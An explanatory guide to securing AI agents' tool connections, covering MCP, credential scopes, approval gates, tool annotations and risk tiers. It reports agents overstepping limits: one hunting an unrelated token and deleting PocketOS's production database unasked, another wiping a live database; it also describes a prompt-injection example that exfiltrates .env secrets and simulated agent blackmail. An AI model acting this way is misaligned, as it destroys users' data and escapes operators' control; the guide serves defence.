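# Proportionate security for AI tool connections: matching credentials, approvals and logs to what a tool can affect

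## What is a tool connection, and what can go wrong with it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, change a database record or send a payment. It uses each outside system through a tool connection, which consists of the tool, the operations it offers (such as reading or deleting a record) and a credential, the key or token that the system accepts as proof of permission. Proportionate security means matching the controls on each operation to how much harm it could do and how reversible that harm is. Wiring money abroad therefore needs much stricter controls than looking up a train time, which needs almost none.

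Without tools, a model can only advise. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model lists the steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar and sending the email. With tools, the model takes these actions itself, which removes the small checks a person makes before clicking Send. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a loop in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls tools repeatedly to complete it.

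### One call, from request to effect

The most widely used standard for these connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The MCP website compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that connects to an outside system such as a mail service, and any compatible agent can then use that system. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

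Suppose a user tells an agent to find the venue's last email and accept the quote in it. With a mail connection over MCP, roughly this happens:

1. The application that runs the agent asks the mail server which tools it offers. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a description in plain language and the inputs it expects.
2. The model reads the user's request alongside that list and picks an operation. Its output at this point is only text in a fixed format: the name of the search tool, with the venue's name as the search term.
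3. The application sends this request on with a credential. The mail provider checks that the credential permits a search, runs the search and returns the messages.
4. The messages go into the conversation. The model reads them and picks the next operation, which is to send a reply to a certain address with a certain text. The request travels the same route, and the provider delivers the email.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request and other software runs the operation, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The controls go between the request and the operation.

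### What a credential, a gate and a log each do

The credential in step 3 is usually a token, a string of characters that the provider issues when the user grants access. A token carries scopes, which specify the kinds of operation it permits. Google's list for Gmail includes one scope for seeing labels and headers but no message text, one for reading messages, one for sending them, and a widest scope for reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's email. The provider enforces these limits on its own machines. Nylas' *OAuth scopes for email explained*, a software vendor's guide, points out that a program with a read-only token cannot send email, even if it tries.

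A connection's reach is everything that someone could read, change or send with its credential, whatever the tool was meant for. The agent in the example needs to read and send email, but if it holds the widest Gmail scope, its reach also includes permanently deleting the whole mailbox. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. A narrow token can also shorten the list of tools the model receives, because an MCP server may leave out any tool that the token's scopes do not permit.

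A credential limits what an agent can do, but one that lets it send messages allows the wrong message as well as the right one. An approval gate lets a reviewer stop the wrong message. The application holds the call, shows the user the address and text, and waits for the user to allow it. The reviewer can also be a second AI model. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation on sensitive operations. Every server must control access, but application makers don't have to follow these recommendations, so an agent can comply with the protocol without ever asking its user for approval. The July 2026 version made it easier for a server to pause during a call and ask the user. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, says it expects to use the feature before running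 a query that would delete data.

A log records which operation the agent called and with what inputs. It doesn't prevent any call, but it lets someone discover a mistake afterwards. For example, if the agent sent an acceptance to the wrong venue on Monday, someone who checks the log on Tuesday can write to both venues. The specification recommends that applications keep a log for audit. Its usefulness depends on how much can still be repaired when someone reads it.

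### Four causes, one kind of damage

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action, and adapts several of its examples from an internal incident log.

The first problem is overeager action, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have allowed. One agent met a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. Anthropic's log includes a case that looks like an honest mistake. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with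 the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

The third cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads to turn it against its user. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to post the contents of ".env", where programmers commonly keep passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". The venue's email in the example above could have contained a similar instruction, which the model would have read in step 4 along with the quote.

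The last risk is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites simulations in which misaligned agents blackmailed their users. Stein adds that the model determines the tendency to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency can do harm. For example, an agent that can only reason may deceive its user but cannot email anyone.

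Fixing the model itself requires a different remedy for each of these. Training an agent to be less eager does little about planted instructions, and a filter for planted instructions does nothing about an honest mix-up over names. Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action. Limiting the agent's reach does this without anyone having to work out why the agent tried. If the token does not permit deletion, the provider rejects the request whether the agent is confused or hijacked. The check is also ordinary software that gives the same answer each time. Christodorescu and colleagues stress the importance of this consistency. A model's training makes bad behaviour less likely without ruling it out, and if a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

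This protection is incomplete. An agent that needs to send email can still send a harmful one. A narrow token also achieves little if the agent can open a file containing a wider one, as the agent with the login error could. General-purpose tools, which drive a web browser or run any code the model writes, are even harder to secure. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, Stein observes, but a browser tool can use the same operation to fetch a file the user needs or to fetch malware.

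### Least privilege, and why proportion has to supplement it

The rule behind narrow credentials is least privilege, one of the design principles for shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017). They recommend this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The paper's glossary includes terms similar to modern controls. A "capability" is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to some object, much like a token. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before getting access, to leave room for human judgment, which is roughly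 an approval gate.

The principle of least privilege is hard to apply exactly to agents. A phone app's developer can list in advance the permissions the app needs, but an agent's task depends on what the user asks for. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", GitLab being a site where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. For that task, the agent should only be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right set of permissions changes. Working out permissions safely from each new request is still a research problem, so in practice most agents will hold standing permissions somewhat wider than their current task requires.

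So someone has to decide where the excess matters, and each remedy has drawbacks. Isolating an agent from the rest of a system takes upkeep, because every new capability needs configuring. Approval requests take up users' attention. Claude Code's users accept 93% of them, and Anthropic reports that people stop looking closely at what they approve. A request before every file read would use up the attention that the user needs for the one request about a payment. These drawbacks are the reason for proportionate security, which puts controls where the possible harm is.

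Claude Code's automatic mode applies a simple version of this idea. File reads and searches run without any check, as do edits inside the project folder, since programmers can review those through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. A reviewing model examines most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services. MCP has labels that serve a similar purpose. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that an application might automatically approve a tool marked read-only if it comes from a trusted server, and ask for confirmation before using one marked destructive. Trust matters because publishers label their own tools, and a malicious publisher can mark any tool "read-only".

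### What agents' tools do now

Agents mostly looked things up in late 2024, judging by the tools developers were installing, but Stein's census shows that this changed quickly, which makes proportionate security more important. Stein searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had starred and entries without clearly described tools, and used a language model to filter out those that were not really servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

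The same language model sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time. Action tools rose from 27% of usage to 65% over the 16 months. (A chart in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter summary of the study, gives the starting share as 24%.) The rise was steeper among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Most of the rise came from browser and computer-control tools, whose possible effects are the hardest to determine.

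"Usage" here means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so if an agent only reads through a server that also has nine tools for writing, its use is still counted mostly as action. The figures are therefore good evidence of what developers connect to their agents, but weaker evidence of what the agents do. Knowing what is connected is arguably more useful for deciding on credentials, because a connection gives an agent the same access even if it leaves most of the tools unused.

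To estimate the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O*NET asks workers how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or money, and converts the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, which score between 50 and 75, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the exception, with more tools for high-stakes occupations than the general pattern predicts. The number of public servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency, where there are fewer ways to reverse a transfer.

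A later and larger count, Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), found 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026. Computing again accounted for most of the tools that matched any occupation. Both counts cover only public tools. Companies also build unpublished servers for their internal systems, and Cohere thinks it plausible that these servers lean towards back-office work.

The finding about medium stakes is of little use for judging a particular connection, because the score applies to the whole occupation. The score can overstate a tool's stakes, since Stein found that tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The score can also understate the stakes. A systems administrator might have one tool that restarts a test machine and another that erases a customer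 database, and both would get the same middling O*NET score.

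## How do you find out what a tool can actually affect?

Judging what a connection can affect requires knowing which credential it uses, what the provider lets that credential do, and who would suffer if the agent did all of it. This is easy to get wrong because people think of a credential in terms of the job they created it for, while the provider checks only what the credential permits. In April 2026, a small software company lost its main database for a weekend because of that difference.

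### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes the software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and wrote code with Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence for Friday 24 April:

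1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. During a routine task it ran into a credential mismatch, which means roughly that a stored login detail was not the one the system expected.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the block of storage in which Railway keeps a database's contents. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
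3. Deleting a volume requires a Railway token. The agent went looking for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains.
4. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. The request named the operation volumeDelete and the volume's ID, and it carried the token. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
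5. The volume held the production database, the live one that PocketOS's customers were using.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence because the model composes it afterwards, but the error described here fits the events. In Anthropic's terms, this looks like overeager action combined with an honest mistake. The agent's instructions included a rule against irreversible commands that the user had not requested, but the rule named commands for git, a version-control system, and the agent deleted a storage volume.

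### Where appearance and reach came apart

Crane thought of the token as a domain token, and writes that PocketOS would never have stored it had anyone known that it could delete volumes. Railway's own report of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had authority over everything in the account. Crane writes that nobody can narrow a Railway token, so each one is effectively a master key, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed. According to Abdelwahab, the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest path gave more access than the job needed. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes for a company's own scripts cover fewer projects or environments, but none covers domain management alone.

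The API also deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard, the control panel on Railway's website, gives users 48 hours to undo a deletion. A developer who knew only the dashboard could reasonably have expected time to undo a mistake. Railway gave the API the same delay after the incident.

The backups disappeared along with the data. Crane says this happened because Railway stores a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups. In Abdelwahab's milder account, an older API route set off a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable on the website. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, in case of events such as a data-centre fire.

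These off-site copies explain why the two accounts of the damage differ so much. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, and that Railway still could not say whether it could retrieve anything newer. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Crane's first report was wrong about which backups existed, but it accurately described what PocketOS could see and restore by itself. A company deciding what to connect to an agent should plan on having only the backups it can see and restore by itself. PocketOS did not know about the off-site copies, could not restore them, and could not find out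 for more than a day whether they would help.

The recovery also came too late for Saturday, when rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### A planning command that erased a database

The PocketOS token could affect more than its owner knew. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), drawing on the developer's own report, describes another case, from 28 July 2026, in which the developer had knowingly given the agent access to production but was surprised by what one command did with that access.

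The developer was reworking a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to its live database, with permission to run commands and repair the table structure. The agent used Prisma, a database management toolkit, to run "migrate diff", a command that works out what changes would turn one database structure into another. To do this, Prisma can replay all the earlier changes in a disposable database, called a shadow database. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database.

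Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's blog, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without requiring confirmation. If a real database's address is entered in the wrong field, a planning step can therefore erase that database. In this case, all 22 tables lost their contents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, lists users, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries among the losses. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated history that Prisma replayed did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies.

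Madden blames the tool rather than the agent, which is a convenient conclusion because the article promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. Antipov puts more weight on the access, noting that the agent worked on the live system without isolation, a restricted role or manual confirmation. I see no need to choose between them, because either a safer command or a narrower credential would have prevented the loss.

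### Mapping a connection's reach

Both cases suggest asking six questions before connecting a tool. Together, the answers describe what the connection can affect.

1. Which operations does the credential permit? The provider's documentation answers this better than the tool's own list does. PocketOS's agent used no prepared tool for the deletion. It wrote the request itself, so an operation counts even if no tool offers it. The map should also record the worst that each operation can do with any input, since a name such as "migrate diff" describes only its normal use.

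2. Which resources and environments do those operations cover? A person knows that "staging" and "production" mean different things, but, as Abdelwahab observes, an API may treat them the same. If one credential opens both, a task in staging can damage production. Addresses in settings files need checking too. Madden describes a request to change a single field that ended with the loss of 87 tables, because the settings file pointed at the production database.

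3. Who else depends on them? The map for PocketOS would have included the rental businesses and the people collecting cars from them. Within a company, it would include colleagues and other programs that use the same database or the same pool of machines.

4. Who outside can the agent reach? Emails, payments and public posts all belong here. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. The sender can retract the offer but not what the supplier has already done. They add that the outsider may itself be an automated agent, which could react before anyone notices the mistake.

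5. Where do the backups sit, and what can delete them? A backup that the same credential can destroy offers no protection against misuse of that credential. The owner should also know how old the newest copy is and whether they can restore it without the provider's help.

6. Can the agent run arbitrary code or find other credentials? If it can, the first five questions apply to every credential it could find, including those in files unrelated to its work. A search of the machine for stored tokens would have turned up the one PocketOS had forgotten about.

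The last question often matters most, because a yes can mean that the agent can affect far more than the other answers suggest. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's hosted MCP server and writes that an agent using it cannot "go rogue", because the server offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's disk. This is true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. An agent that can also run commands on a laptop, and finds an old token there, can call the API directly.

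The same questions have different answers for the agent from the earlier example, which reads a venue's quote and accepts it by email. Suppose its token permits reading and sending but not deleting, so the fifth question hardly matters. The second matters more than it first seems because the token opens the whole mailbox, not just the venue's messages. The fourth covers anyone who receives an email from the agent, including the venue, which may turn away other customers once it has the acceptance. The sixth matters because many websites send password-reset links by email, so an agent that can read a mailbox and open web pages may be able to get into other accounts.

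Any such map will have gaps. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an operation such as booking a flight is a single step for the caller but sets off a series of operations at the provider that the caller cannot see. PocketOS could not have discovered the chain of deletions behind volumeDelete from the request alone. Where the documentation leaves an operation's effects unclear, the safe course is to assume the wider effect or to try the operation on a test account that contains nothing of value.

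### What a tool's own labels offer

Answering six questions for every connection takes work, and it would be much quicker to read the answers off the tool. MCP's labels go some way towards this. The read-only and destructive labels from the earlier example belong to a set of four, called annotations, which MCP introduced in March 2025. All four are optional, and each is a simple true-or-false value. Model Context Protocol Blog gives the defaults and an example of what an application might do with each:

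| Label | Meaning when true | If the author leaves it out | What an application may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | True | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with people or systems outside | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

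The third label concerns a problem with retries that Trofimov and Novikov describe. An agent pays an invoice, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent tries again. If the payment service does not recognise the second request as a repeat, the customer pays twice.

An application that follows the cautious defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool can destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Applications vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. As of March 2026, no MCP application let users filter tools by label or showed the labels when asking for approval.

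Nothing in the protocol compares a label with the server's code, so a server's author can supply a false one undetected. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that the typical application passes along every tool a server advertises, and that accepting a server also means accepting any tools it adds later. A tool that was harmless when reviewed can therefore change later.

When the labels were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag that it knows it cannot trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification calls every label a hint, requires applications to distrust hints unless they trust the server, and leaves each application to decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for MCP's Java software kit, Model Context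 Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, repeats the warning and applies it even to a tool's display title.

It is reasonable to accept any author's label that a tool is destructive, because a dishonest author has little to gain by marking a harmless tool that way. Labels that mark a tool as harmless need checking, even when the author is honest, because the author may be mistaken. For example, someone who turned Prisma's planning command into an MCP tool might well mistakenly mark it read-only, because comparing two structures sounds like reading.

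Even accurate labels would answer only some of the six questions. A deletion tool has the same label whether its credential gives access to an empty test copy or a company's only customer database. Labels also don't cover backups or the people who depend on the data. A label could not have helped in the PocketOS case, because the agent made its request without going through a labelled tool.

### How often labels are missing or wrong

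Estimates of the share of tools without annotations range from about a quarter to more than four-fifths, depending on where the researchers looked. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on remote servers that were listed in MCP's official registry and reachable in July 2026. They found that 26.0% had no annotations and only 3.1% declared a destructive operation.

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 servers that users install on their own machines and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so studies of popular servers probably overstate how common annotations are. In a third sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware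 Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (18%).

The gap between the first two figures may reflect who publishes each kind of server. Companies that host a service for customers have more reason to fill in optional fields than hobbyists who publish a package, though neither study tests this. Afsar also found that authors label tools out of habit rather than deciding tool by tool. Of the 194 working servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. This makes missing labels easy to spot before connecting a server. But an application following the cautious defaults would ask for confirmation on every call to most of these servers, even for simple lookups, and its user would soon stop paying attention.

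These figures count the labels that exist but don't measure whether they are true. The closest evidence on accuracy is about tools' written descriptions. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them. A language model judged each pair twice, asked once whether the description matched the code and once whether it did not, and a further round settled disagreements. The description and the code did not match in 9.93% of the pairs.

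That figure overstates the danger in one respect, because the most common fault was a description that included functions the code didn't have. If a search tool is described as covering cloud storage but only searches local files, it will disappoint its user without harming anyone. Tools with effects that their descriptions leave out are more worrying. Shi and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also saves each city a user asks about, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Its author may have meant no harm, but the user would reasonably think the tool only reads data. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the faulty tools, so a mismatch in one tool is a good reason to check the others on the same server.

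Descriptions of individual inputs seem worse. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found wrong explanations of inputs on 3,449 of 10,831 servers, nearly a third. The July deletion came from a value in the wrong field, so this kind of error may be more serious than it sounds.

### Proposals for better labels

None of the four labels indicates whether an action can be undone. A tool that moves a file to the trash and one that erases it permanently could both count as destructive. Model Context Protocol Blog (2026), in what appears to be a draft of its March article, sketches a "reversibleHint" to separate them and an "egressHint" for tools that can send data out. Currently, openWorldHint does not distinguish tools that can send data out from those that only read from outside.

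The formal proposals have moved slowly. Five were open in March 2026, and in April the project set up a group to consider them together, with members from companies including GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four drafts for the group to discuss. One, which GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote after running into gaps in their own products, would add labels for trust and for sensitive data. Another would let an application check with the server, before a call, which labels apply to the exact inputs it is about to send. This would help with a file tool that can both read and delete, which today has to carry the label for its most dangerous use even when the agent is only reading.

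The group can recommend changes but cannot make them, and in late November its page still listed the same open questions as in April, including whether MCP needs more labels. A 28 November copy of Model Context Protocol's index of proposals shows dozens as accepted or final, but none of the label proposals are among them. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). On the usual timetable, a proposal must be final by mid-January, about two and a half months earlier, or wait for a later release.

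MCP already lets a server attach private fields to a tool. A company that runs both the server and the application could use these fields to record whether an operation is reversible and which environment it affects. It could then write its application to act on that information, which off-the-shelf applications would ignore.

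## How do reversibility and consequences become risk tiers?

A map of everything a connection can affect may list dozens of operations, and nobody has time to guard them all equally. Deciding which ones matter most means rating five quantities:

- Severity is how much harm a mistake does to each person or system it touches. A meeting at the wrong time is a nuisance, whereas a leaked password can let a stranger into an account.
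- Breadth is the number of people and systems that suffer the effect. A mistake in one draft reaches one reader, but the same mistake in a company-wide email template reaches everyone who gets the email.
- Likelihood is how often the operation goes wrong, whether through a mistake or an attack.
- Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the effect.
- Time until someone notices matters because harm can build up in the meantime and the chance to undo it can expire. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions only helps a customer who spots the deletion within 48 hours.

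None of these can replace the others. For example, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines "blast radius" as the distance between two actions in a company's hierarchy of systems, weighted by how sensitive those systems are. Parisel warns that this distance does not measure severity. Reading a file and deleting it are zero distance apart because both actions concern the same file.

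### Unrecovered loss

Severity is the obvious quantity to rank by, but it usually describes the harm before anyone has tried to repair it. Unrecovered loss is the harm that remains after people have undone everything they can. It has three parts:

unrecovered loss = harm before the repair + cost of the repair + harm that no repair can reach

PocketOS got its data back, so most of its loss came from the first two parts: a disrupted Saturday for its customers and the work of rebuilding their bookings.

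Ranking operations by severity alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a shop's agent deletes the order database and, the same morning, emails the customer list to a stranger. The hosting company keeps deleted databases for 48 hours, and staff notice the deletion within ten minutes and restore the data. The email causes the larger unrecovered loss, because the stranger still has the list. A severity ranking would still put the deletion first, because the shop cannot trade without its orders.

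eLandings' *Categories of Harm and Impact Definitions*, from a reporting system for Alaska's fisheries, is a precedent for rating harm this way. It grades financial harm by how much of the loss is "unrecoverable", so money that can be recovered does not count.

Whether an effect counts as undone depends on the definition. According to *POLAR* (2026), classical AI planning treats an action as reversible if some sequence of steps restores the initial state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three stricter requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. PocketOS failed the second requirement because only Railway could restore the off-site copies.

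Restoring the earlier state can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, changed a different paragraph to simulate a colleague's later edit, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four test files, this erased the later change along with the agent's mistake. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later change, but could not resolve cases where both edits fell on the same line. An undo button therefore becomes less useful the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, because people do more legitimate work in the meantime.

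*Revisable by Design* (2026) classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would be prohibitively expensive. This makes sense for a small company, which may know how to rebuild a year of records but be unable to afford it.

### Why nobody can undo a disclosure

Restoring a backup cannot undo a disclosure. If an agent shows one employee's salary to another, the payroll records are unchanged, so there is nothing to restore. A backup cannot undo a message to an outsider either, and the recipient may have read, forwarded or acted on it before any correction arrives.

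Schemes based only on changes to records miss this kind of harm. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sorts 968 tools by keywords for research on how agents choose tools. It places 920 of them in the lowest tier, which covers read-only operations, including access to financial data. That may be adequate for the research, but a company that copied the scheme would put reading its bank statements in the same risk tier as reading a weather forecast.

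*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates what an agent can do separately from the data it may see. The first rating treats an agent that reads without supervision as less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. The data rating can then raise the reading agent's assessed risk considerably.

The harm from reading private data comes when a later step sends the data to an outsider, for example in an email, so it is reasonable to rate private reading above public lookups but below sending. The exception is a public lookup whose query reveals private information. A web search for a patient's name and illness reads only public pages, but it discloses those details to the search company.

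### What government schemes provide

US federal agencies have used a common scale for possible harm since 2004, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, known as FIPS 199. An agency considers three kinds of failure for each type of information it holds. A loss of confidentiality means someone sees the information without permission, a loss of integrity means someone wrongly changes or destroys it, and a loss of availability means people who need it cannot get it.

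The agency rates the possible impact of each failure as low, moderate or high. The impact is low if the organisation can still perform its main functions, but noticeably less well. It is moderate if the organisation performs them significantly less well, or if someone suffers significant harm short of death or life-threatening injury. It is high if the organisation cannot perform one or more of its main functions, or if the failure causes major financial loss or threatens lives.

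A computer system gets separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set by the highest rating of any information it holds. NIST calls this the "high water mark". In one of its examples, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine office records, rated low for all three. The system is therefore rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. *Determining Impact to Your Assets*, a guide from the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, explains that a companion standard, FIPS 200, then reduces the three ratings to one overall level, again using the highest.

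Taking the highest rating ensures that one dangerous item is not overlooked because the rest of the information is harmless. For agents, the rule works well within a single operation, which should be rated by its worst effect. If the rule were applied to a whole connection, drafting an email would be in the same tier as erasing the mailbox. FIPS 199 leaves likelihood to a separate risk assessment and does not mention reversibility. Its nearest equivalent is the extent and duration of a disruption.

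In May 2026, Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations to classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Its examples of actions where an error would have serious consequences are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. It gives no scale or thresholds. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would leave few actions to classify. But it recommends human approval for high-impact actions, so the agencies presumably expect some agents to attempt them.

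ASD's ACSC adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A test by Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, supports that advice. They took recorded agent tasks, changed one risk factor at a time and asked 20 models for the next action. When they removed the review that would have come before the action took effect, the models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had previously handled safely.

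Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact and lists factors for each. Impact depends on the tolerance for error in the line of work, the agent's access to sensitive data and outside systems, the range of its actions, and how reversible they are. Likelihood rises with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted content, and reliance on agents from outside suppliers.

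To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that emails outside parties. But rescheduling can also have effects that are hard to undo, since an attendee may cancel a train before the meeting is moved back. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which uses four levels for research on small models, puts a private calendar entry in the second level but a rescheduled meeting that notifies its attendees in the third.

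IMDA also describes how Dayos, a business software company, turned such factors into tiers. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fell into the lowest tier, including password resets and requests for access, and Dayos considers all of these fully reversible. Access requests seem less reversible than that, because Dayos can withdraw access it gave to the wrong person but can't undo what that person read in the meantime. A reviewer checks only a sample of these actions biweekly, so a mistake could last for days.

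All three schemes rate consequences for the particular organisation, so the same action can be minor in one company and severe in another. In the two from 2026, reversibility also matters. None explains how to rank a severe but reversible mistake against a mild but permanent one, or gives a figure at which a loss becomes serious, so each company has to decide both.

### A scale with numbers

In 2026 Anthropic used a numerical scale to grade harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model gave each session a score from 0 to 10, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three points on the scale:

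- 0 is a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- 7 is harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

A second scale, from 0 to 10, measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This separated harm the user had requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

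Concrete examples like these make a scale much easier to apply than words such as "serious". The top example is a disclosure, which is consistent with ranking by unrecovered loss. However, a single score combines how severe, how widespread and how hard to undo a harm is, and a real harm can be high on one of these and low on another. Deleted production rows might be restored from a backup in five minutes or lost for good, and both cases would score 7 based on the published examples.

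The scale also grades harm after it has happened, but a company choosing controls has to rate an operation beforehand. Eleven levels are probably too many for that purpose. Distinguishing a 6 from a 7 is useful only if the two scores lead to different controls, and few companies would maintain eleven sets of controls.

### Four tiers, eight operations

Four tiers are enough to separate the cases that need different treatment. An operation's tier comes from these steps:

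1. If the operation only reads public information, and the request itself reveals nothing private, it belongs in Tier 0.
2. Otherwise, imagine the worst call that could plausibly happen with this credential, and estimate the unrecovered loss.
3. If the operation only reads private data, or if the company can fully undo the change before any outsider sees it, it belongs in Tier 1.
4. If nobody can undo the effect and the remaining harm is serious, it belongs in Tier 3.
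5. Everything else belongs in Tier 2. These operations are costly to undo or reach outsiders.

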